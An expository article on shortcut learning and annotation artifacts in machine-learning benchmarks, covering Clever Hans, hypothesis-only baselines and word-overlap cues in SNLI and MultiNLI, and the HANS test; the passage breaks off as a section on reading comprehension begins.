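# Shortcut learning, annotation artifacts and the gap between a benchmark and the ability it is meant to measure

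## What a benchmark measures and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model scores well on a test by using a rule that has little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. A common example is a program that recognises cows by the grass around them. It does well on ordinary photographs, because most cows in them stand in fields, but it fails when the cow is on a beach. Researchers have found such rules behind high scores in language inference, reading comprehension and image recognition.

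A benchmark consists of a dataset, a scoring rule and a comparison of models by score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community of researchers has to adopt the dataset as its shared way of comparing methods. They trace the practice to the 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a "common task framework" for speech recognition and machine translation. It had public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee who scored their programs. Researchers who used to get new results about twice a year could now run a comparison every hour. Those early tasks were narrow and practical. Later benchmarks were meant to measure a much more general ability, such as "language understanding", and people came to read the scores as evidence of that ability, which is called the benchmark's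 intended capability.

### From an ability to a score

To measure an ability, the makers of a benchmark have to choose a task and a way to score it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the score is the number of answers that exactly match the stored ones.

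Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, distinguishes a task's intension from its extension. The intension is a description of the task in words, usually an informal one that relies on outside notions such as "translation" or "is true of". The extension is a set of examples, each pairing an input with the right output. To produce the examples, the benchmark's makers must turn the description into an instruction that a worker can follow. In Schlangen's example, "Classify whether one sentence entails another" becomes a request to mark whether a situation that fits sentence A could normally fit sentence B as well. The workers' answers become the labels. The makers then typically shuffle the examples, set some aside as a test set and release the rest for training.

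People who do the task read its description, but a model trained on the dataset gets only the examples. The model therefore doesn't learn requirements that the description implies but that aren't needed to get the examples right.

Schlangen distinguishes between verifying a dataset, which means confirming that each label is right, and validating it, which means arguing that the examples represent the task well. Validation has much less of a standard procedure. A collection of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass verification but would still represent image description in general poorly. One partial test of validity is to withhold from a model some information that the task should require. For example, if the answer to a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures is "yes" exactly when the question mentions a giraffe, a model could score perfectly without the pictures. According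 to Schlangen, such a result counts first against the dataset, and the task as described in words may still be sound.

Makers of recent benchmarks have given this step little attention. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% included a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested because the ability had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined space of possible items. Another 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was readily available, and a further 27.0% did so in part. In such cases the dataset and its scoring rule can become an operational definition of the ability, which defines it by the procedure that measures it.

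### What the test error estimates

An i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test set consists of examples drawn at random from the same source as the training examples. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The split provides a limited guarantee.

Take a model f and a test set of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. Let the loss ℓ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The measured error, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the empirical error, is the share of wrong answers:

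R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected error is the average loss over an endless supply of new examples from the same distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the measured error is a fair estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. When these conditions hold, a model that gets 9% of 10,000 test items wrong has an expected error within about 0.6 percentage points of 9%, at the 95% confidence level.

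Both formulas contain a model, inputs, labels and a loss, but not the intended capability. Two models that give the same answers on this distribution have the same measured error and the same expected error, even if one recognises cows and the other recognises grass. A larger test set of the same kind would not distinguish them, because it would only estimate the expected error more precisely. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore write the inference from score to ability as a measurement and a set of assumptions that together yield the conclusion. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting its score as a measure of the ability.

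### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a toy problem. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars. The network can therefore classify the training pictures by height and side together (neither is enough alone), by the number of white pixels, or by shape, which is what most people would use.

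A decision rule is any way of assigning an output to every input. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" is one, since every picture has white pixels.
2. Rules that get the training examples right. Some of these fail on new examples from the same source, as a rule that had merely memorised the training pictures would. This is overfitting.
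3. Rules that also get an i.i.d. test set right. Shape, size and position all belong here.
4. The intended solution, which goes on working when the test changes. Here it is shape.

Shortcuts are the rules that are in the third set but not the fourth. An i.i.d. test catches overfitting, as it was designed to, but it cannot catch a shortcut. That requires an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data but still have a well-defined right answer. There are two obvious ways to build one for the toy problem.

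| Rule | Same source as training | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | works | works | works |
| Size (white pixels) | works | works | fails |
| Position | works | fails | works |

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer, fully connected network on these pictures, it did very well on new pictures of the same kind. With position controlled for, it dropped to random guessing. It had learned position. (A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

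The table also shows that the method is limited, because each changed test exposes only the rules that depend on what it changes. A model that passes with randomised positions might be using shape or counting pixels. To find out which, someone would first have to think of testing for size.

Geirhos and colleagues list three requirements for a good out-of-distribution test: a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined intended solution, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Testing a classifier of natural photographs on white noise would meet the first requirement but not the second, because noise has no right label. The third requirement is more practical than logical, and it means that a good test may no longer be good once models improve.

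People decide that shape is the right answer, since nothing in the training pictures marks it as such. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with a standard research dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. The background is an illegitimate cue for classifying the birds by their own features, but it would be the relevant feature for sorting the pictures by habitat, and the bird would then be the illegitimate cue. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the purpose as well as the data.

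### Clever Hans

The classic model for a test that removes a cue comes from psychology. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans in Berlin. Hans tapped out answers with a forefoot and seemed able to do sums, read, spell and name musical notes. Strangers got correct answers even when von Osten was away, which made simple fraud hard to believe. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men examined Hans, but only to see whether the questioners were using tricks, and they found none. Many people wrongly concluded that the group had declared Hans able to think.

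The psychologist Carl Stumpf, one of the thirteen, then organised a proper investigation, which ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst described the experiments in *Clever Hans* (1907). In one series he showed the horse cards with numerals on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans answered correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the test knowing the answers.

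The problems in the failed trials were no harder, and each still had one right answer. The only difference was that the questioner didn't know it. Hans was therefore picking up something from the questioner, and Pfungst used large blinders to test whether he did so by sight. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst recorded another 11 trials separately because he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner.

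That last precaution mattered. In trials with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see past the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether he had managed it. He answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see. On that count, a little over half the answers would have been right with his vision supposedly blocked, so a control that only partly removed the visual cues would have suggested that Hans did not need them.

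Pfungst found the signal by watching the questioners. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials like this gave the same result. They are stronger evidence than the blinders alone, because they show that the cue determined the answer even when the answer was wrong.

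Hans's public performances were, in effect, i.i.d. tests. The questioner nearly always knew the answer, just as in training, and more performances of the same kind would only have added to his reputation. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, calls any music-analysis system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but does not, and Steinmann and colleagues treat "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for the use of shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from Lloyd Morgan's work in animal psychology to caution against crediting a model with a higher ability when a shortcut is enough to explain its result.

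Machine-learning researchers also use the reverse of Pfungst's control, which removed the cue and left the problem intact. In a partial-input baseline, they remove an essential part of the problem, such as the picture in a question about a picture. A high score then shows that the remaining input contains cues to the answer.

### Artifact, shortcut and drift

An annotation artifact is a pattern that people leave in the data when they write or label it, and that helps predict the label. Other misleading patterns come from the world, as with waterbirds on water, or from sampling, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. All of these patterns are properties of a dataset, and one becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Finding such a pattern in the data does not yet show that a model given the full input relies on it.

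*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested whether models that could rely on artifacts actually do so in language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence makes a second one true, false or neither. Srikanth and Rudinger picked examples that simple models could often label without proper use of the first sentence, and rewrote that sentence by hand so that the right label changed. They left the second sentence, including any artifacts, unchanged, so a model that relied on the artifacts alone would have kept giving the old label. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the ordinary data with its artifacts, gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% for the sixth, from "neither" to "true". These figures are rough, with 50 examples of each kind, but they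 show that the model used the first sentence much of the time and that the artifacts still had some influence.

More recently Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured the two things separately. They count an attribute A as a data artifact if its presence changes the probability of a label:

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

This definition would include the word "awful" in a hostile film review, so it must also require that the attribute is irrelevant to the task. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten such patterns in MultiNLI, a large language-inference dataset. They had one language model edit each pattern out of examples while keeping the relation between the sentences, had another check the edits, and measured how much a trained classifier's prediction changed. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern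 of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its label by about ten. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for any single pattern, and findings that a model relied on a pattern are somewhat less certain than findings that it did not.

Drift is a gap in interpretation, between what people take a score to show and what a model must do to earn it. It can occur without any shortcut. A model trained on the giraffe collection might describe giraffes from the animals' own features, but anyone who reported its score as a measure of image description in general would still be claiming too much. A shortcut can also occur without drift. If a firm sorts photographs from one unchanging source and wants to know only how many its model will get wrong next month, it can use the test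 error to estimate this, even if the model relies on the grass.

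## How written hypotheses gave away the labels in natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if a person who accepted the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if they would conclude that it is false, and neutral otherwise. In an example from Tsuchiya (2018), *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool" is an entailment after "Two boys are swimming in the pool", neutral after "Two girls are playing basketball", and a contradiction after "Two women are swimming in the pool". Since the same hypothesis can have any of the three labels, nobody should be able to work out the label from the hypothesis alone.

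*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes the view that solving natural language inference perfectly would take human-level language understanding. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* offers the dataset both as a resource for building language models and as a benchmark for systems that represent the meaning of text. The task was therefore meant to measure a much broader ability than sorting the pairs of photo captions in the dataset.

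### How workers wrote the sentences

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built SNLI because earlier datasets were too small for training neural networks. The best-known ones had fewer than a thousand examples each. Many also contained pairs with no clear label. For example, a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of one sinking in the Atlantic if both describe the same event, but not if they describe two different ones. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having both sentences describe the same photograph. They collected the data as follows:

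1. They took the premises from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs.
2. They showed each caption, without its photograph, to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.
3. The worker wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These requests supplied the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, so the three labels were almost equally common.
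4. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers chose a label after reading both sentences. If at least three of the five labels agreed, counting the writer's own, that label became the final one.
5. Bowman and colleagues divided the pairs into about 550,000 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing, and kept each original caption in only one of these sets.

About 2,500 workers took part. The instructions included a sample answer for each request, all based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

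| Request | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Definitely true | There are animals outdoors. |
| Might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The extra labelling in step 4 went well. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of the pairs, all five agreed for 58%, and the final label matched the writer's in 91% of cases. In Schlangen's terms, this verified the dataset, because it confirmed that the labels were right for the sentences. It could not reveal a pattern across thousands of pairs. A worker who reads a caption about people in a park, and then a sentence saying that nobody is outside, correctly marks a contradiction and has no reason to ask how often "nobody" appears in other contradictions.

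### A habit for each label

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the first detailed account of these patterns in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, was a co-author. The team illustrated the patterns with three sentences written for one caption, about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The possible one said that the woman was selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the false one said that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks".

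To write something definitely true, workers tended to make the caption vaguer. They replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", turned exact numbers into "some" or "at least", and left out whether a person was a man or a woman. To write something that might be true, they added a detail the caption didn't mention, such as a purpose, a cause, or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". To write something false, they often used "no", "nobody" or "never". They also said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

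Hypothesis length also correlated with the label. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailments had seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues think the sample answers probably primed the workers. The true sample contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, and the possible one adds a purpose. This is plausible, but they did not run the task with different samples to compare. Priming also can't explain why workers used negation, because the false sample has none. A simpler explanation for all three habits is that workers had to produce many sentences quickly, and each request had an easy method that worked with almost any caption.

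### Measuring how much a word reveals

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) · p(class) ) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

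PMI(word, class) = log [ p(class | word) / p(class) ]

The fraction is now the probability of the label once the word is known, divided by its probability beforehand. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "sleeping" occurred 108 times, and 88% of those occurrences were in contradictions. Contradictions make up about a third of the dataset, so the fraction is 0.88 / 0.333, which means the word makes a contradiction about 2.6 times as likely. The natural logarithm of the fraction is about 0.97. With three equally common labels, the highest possible fraction is 3, and "Nobody" has this value because all 52 of its occurrences were in contradictions.

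Rare words can get a high PMI by accident, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before ranking. If a word occurs ten times, always in contradictions, its counts for the three labels go from 10, 0 and 0 to 110, 100 and 100. Its apparent probability of contradiction drops from 100% to 35%, barely above the third that equal counts would give. For a word that occurred 3,000 times in contradictions and never elsewhere, the probability would still be 94%.

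Any single word reveals the label for only a small share of the dataset. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the hypotheses labeled contradiction. A model that relies on such words therefore needs many of them to label much of the dataset.

### Scoring without the premise

The hypothesis-only baseline measures how well all these cues combined predict the label. A researcher deletes every premise from the training and test sets, trains a new model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and compares its score with the majority rate, which is the score for always choosing the most common label.

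Tsuchiya did this with naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods of classifying text. For each label, the method starts with how common the label is, then multiplies by how common each word of the hypothesis is among hypotheses with that label. It chooses the label with the largest product. Word order has no effect. The method got 63.3% of the SNLI test pairs right, while always choosing the most common label would have got 34.3%. It identified 68% of the entailments and 61% of both the neutral pairs and the contradictions, so negation was not the only clue to the labels.

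Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a standard text classifier that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of adjacent words, and reached 67.0% on SNLI. They also tested it on MultiNLI, a later dataset of the same design whose premises come from several kinds of text, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. The classifier scored 53.9% on the test set drawn from the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3% on the one drawn from different kinds. Always choosing the most common label would have scored just over 35% on either. The small difference between the test sets suggests that most of the cues came from the way people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label, since cues tied to a subject would have been less useful on new kinds of text.

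Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives test-set accuracies in percent, except for MultiNLI, where they used development data because the test labels were not public.

| Dataset | Number of pairs | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority rate | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | Workers wrote them to order | 34.3 | 69.0 |
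| MultiNLI | 425,000 | Workers wrote them to order | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | Templates about participants in an event | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Premises with a word automatically replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Automatically generated sentences | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | 10,000 | Existing sentences changed by rules | 56.9 | 56.9 |
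| MPE | 10,000 | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | Premises with a pronoun filled in | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the majority rate on six of the ten datasets. The gains, as a proportion of the majority rate, were largest on the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses on request. On SPR, the model even beat the best published result for a model that used both sentences (80.6%).

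The causes differed between datasets, and not all of them were annotation artifacts. One hypothesis in SPR is that experts were sentient, and another is that a campaign was sentient. Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge these without the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. In FN+, replacing words automatically often produced ungrammatical sentences, which were usually labelled as not entailed. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 50 hypotheses the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

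The four datasets on which the model did no better than the majority rate are also the four smallest, which makes those results harder to interpret. Learning hundreds of weak cues takes many examples, so the model may have missed cues that were there because it had too little data. Tsuchiya got the same result on SICK, where naive Bayes labelled all but 8 of the 4,927 test sentences neutral. He suggests that SICK lacks SNLI's bias because rules produced its sentences. This is reasonable, since both datasets describe similar scenes in similar words, but a lack of data could also explain the result. His model had only 4,500 SICK pairs to learn from, compared with about 550,000 from SNLI.

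### From the data to the models

These results show that a model could score well on SNLI without the premise. To find out whether the leading models did so, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had not. They trained three strong models on the full training data, with both sentences, and scored them on each part. DIIN, a neural network that compares the two sentences word by word, did best of the three on SNLI. It got 93.4% of the Easy examples right and 72.7% of the Hard ones.

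Since fastText had labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, the full score follows from the two parts:

0.670 × 93.4% + 0.330 × 72.7% = 62.6% + 24.0% = 86.6%

This matches DIIN's reported score of 86.5%, apart from rounding. The same calculation shows where the errors were:

| Part of the SNLI test set | Share of all examples | DIIN right | DIIN wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.0% | 62.6% | 4.4% |
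| Hard | 33.0% | 24.0% | 9.0% |
| Together | 100% | 86.6% | 13.4% |

Two thirds of DIIN's errors came from the Hard third of the test set. Most of the correct answers from DIIN and similar models came from the Easy examples, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded from this that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. That argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the test set was Easy. Easy examples supplied 72% of DIIN's correct answers, but they would have supplied 67% if DIIN had been equally accurate on both parts.

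The Hard score is better evidence, because on every Hard example the cues that fastText used lead to a wrong label. A model that copied fastText would score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 33%. DIIN scored 72.7%, so it must have got a good deal of information from the premise. It was also about 21 points less accurate than on the Easy examples, as one would expect if the cues in the hypothesis still influenced its answers. But part of this gap may exist because pairs with unusual hypotheses are more difficult or more ambiguous even for a reader who ignores the cues.

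Tsuchiya tested more directly whether models rely on the hypothesis to predict labels. He trained two neural networks on complete SNLI pairs, then replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. The first network's overall accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1%, and the second's from 81.4% to 48.6%. On his own version of the Hard examples, both fell to about 34%, close to chance. On the Easy examples they still scored 66.0% and 56.7%, so they had learned to get labels from the hypothesis even though they were trained with the premises. The first network had scored 87.8% on the Easy examples with the premises intact, so the premises helped there too.

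Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object to tests of this kind. A premise of unknown words is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's answers may reflect the strangeness of the input rather than how the model treats normal pairs. They instead replace the premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset. For example, if the new premise is "The dog barked" and the hypothesis is "The other men were shuffled around", the answer should be neutral. They count how often the swap changes a model's answer when that answer was first entailment or contradiction. They checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand and found that, for the three inference datasets, the answer should change in every case.

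They ran this test on ten datasets, including some for reading comprehension, paraphrase detection and questions about images, and found that how much a model relied on only part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. Models did not always rely on a cue just because it was there. They also tested GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. When they put more worked examples into its prompt, its accuracy on the test data rose, but it made less use of the full input, changing its answer less often when they swapped part of it.

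Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises by hand and found that RoBERTa used the premise much of the time. They conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model trained on complete pairs might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that it is. The hypothesis-only model and the full model are separate models with different training data. In their thought experiment, a person who had to learn the task from hypotheses alone could learn only the artifacts, but might learn to do the task properly if given both sentences. In their own experiments, RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on complete pairs.

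A model that uses the premise may still use it badly. If a model answered entailment whenever the two sentences shared many words, it would pass the swapping test of Elazar and colleagues, since a random premise would share few words with the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only baseline would also miss this rule, because the rule depends on both sentences.

### Cues that need both sentences

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that a dataset can pass every partial-input test and still be trivial to solve. They added a code word to the start of each premise and hypothesis in SNLI, so that the two code words together gave the label. For example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment if the premise had A, but contradiction if it had C. Neither code word alone gave any information about the label, so a model with only one of the sentences could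 do no better than chance, while a model with both could score 100% without reading the rest. Similarly, in the toy problem of Geirhos and colleagues, height and side together distinguished stars from moons, but neither did so alone.

They then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding a single word from the premise, its last noun, raised the score to 74.6% and reduced the number of errors by 15%. In one of the corrected examples, the premise described a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The classifier answered entailment from the hypothesis alone, but changed to contradiction when it also had the word "camera". The most similar training examples were about children who smiled at a camera in the premise and cried in the hypothesis.

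Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun seems useless to a person. That is fair for "camera" but less so for "train", another of their examples, where the hypothesis was about a boy playing with toys and the full premise mentioned a toy train. Because the noun carries some relevant meaning there, the 15% is better read as an upper limit on what this artifact accounts for. Their main point, that a low hypothesis-only score rules out only one kind of flaw, doesn't depend on the number. SICK is a real example, since Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that negation, word overlap and similar features predicted its labels well.

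In SNLI, the word overlap between premise and hypothesis also hints at the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Workers could write a true sentence by deleting part of the caption. A model could learn that a hypothesis made up of the premise's words is true, and this rule would nearly always work on SNLI's own test set.

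### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test for three rules of this kind. Under the word-overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subsequence rule is the special case in which those words appear next to each other and in the same order in the premise. The constituent rule is narrower, because the words must also form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

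McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training examples to which each rule applies:

| Rule | A pair on which it fails | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

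Even the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule may not have taught a model much about word order. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation from the premise.

To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They used only verbs that occurred in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each construction a template needed. They used two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction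 and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

HANS is an out-of-distribution test that can distinguish a model that follows one of the rules from one that is confused by the odd sentences. The first should get nearly all the supporting pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, while the second should make errors on both. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT had already learned from a large amount of other text. The table shows their accuracies in percent. Guessing would give 50% in each of the last six columns.

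| Model | MultiNLI test set | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered entailment almost every time. BERT, the best of them on MultiNLI, got about 55% of HANS right overall, only slightly more than a model that always gave that answer. Its results varied with the type of sentence. It was right about half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" was not entailed, but it scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". (Single results for BERT on HANS need some caution,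 because copies trained in the same way can differ widely.)

The models' errors on HANS were almost all on non-entailed pairs, and the difficulty of the sentences can't explain that. McCoy and colleagues gave some of the sentences to 95 workers on Mechanical Turk, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The workers found HANS harder than crowd workers in an earlier study had found MultiNLI, where accuracy was 92%, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Their average may be somewhat too high, since McCoy and colleagues left out another 105 workers who had failed simple control questions.

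### Whether the model or the data was to blame

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether these models could learn the distinctions at all. They added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%, and trained the models again. BERT and ESIM now scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DA, which cannot represent word order, still failed on many pairs that depend on it. For the other models, the main problem had evidently been the original training data, which did little to steer them away from relying on overlap.

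A perfect score after training on the same templates could also mean that a model has memorised them. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on them. BERT did well on some of these. On pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors", where the first sentence does not entail the second, its score rose from 8% without the added data to 84% with it. But on passive sentences, BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. The added data included only passives whose hypothesis did not follow, and BERT's score on passives whose hypothesis did follow fell from 100% to 0%.

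They also tested BERT on an existing set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, which HANS does not cover. The added data raised accuracy on the short non-entailed sentences from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. The benefit of the extra training therefore extended beyond the templates, but it was much smaller for sentences less like the training examples.

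### Where the matter stands

In 2026 researchers were still finding these cues in models trained on the old datasets, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with MultiNLI. Others were trying to train models not to rely on them. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) first trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, then trained a second model on complete pairs, giving less weight to examples on which the first was confident. The model was small, with 14 million parameters. Its accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training, and its agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

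This is weak evidence that the method works. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The first figure can't be right if all the results are for the same test set. With one model right on 57.7% of the examples and the other on 89.1%, both must be right on at least 46.8%, but their reported agreement is only 45.0%. The second figure is possible, but then even a model that made no mistakes would agree with the hypothesis-only model on the 45.8% of examples the latter got right. Agreement after ordinary training was only about four points higher, so there was little excess agreement to remove.

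People also use language models differently now than in 2019. The models in the HANS experiments were trained on MultiNLI and could pick up its writers' habits directly. Today's much larger models usually get a written instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and need no training on MultiNLI. The near-zero scores on HANS therefore don't measure what current models can do. The GPT-3 result of Elazar and colleagues suggests that the worked examples can still matter, since adding more made the model use less of the input.

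Language models now write training and test data too, and this can produce artifacts like those in SNLI. A model asked to write a definitely false sentence for each of thousands of captions may reuse a few phrases that nearly always work. Anyone who builds a dataset this way can easily run the hypothesis-only baseline before release, and should also test for cues that depend on both sentences, such as word overlap.

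## Reading comprehension tests passed without the reading

In a machine reading comprehension test, a program gets a passage and a question about it and has to find the answer. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found that programs could earn much of the score on several of the best-known tests without following the passage, or without having both the passage and the question. The designers of these tests had expected both to be necessary.

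### One sentence out of thirty

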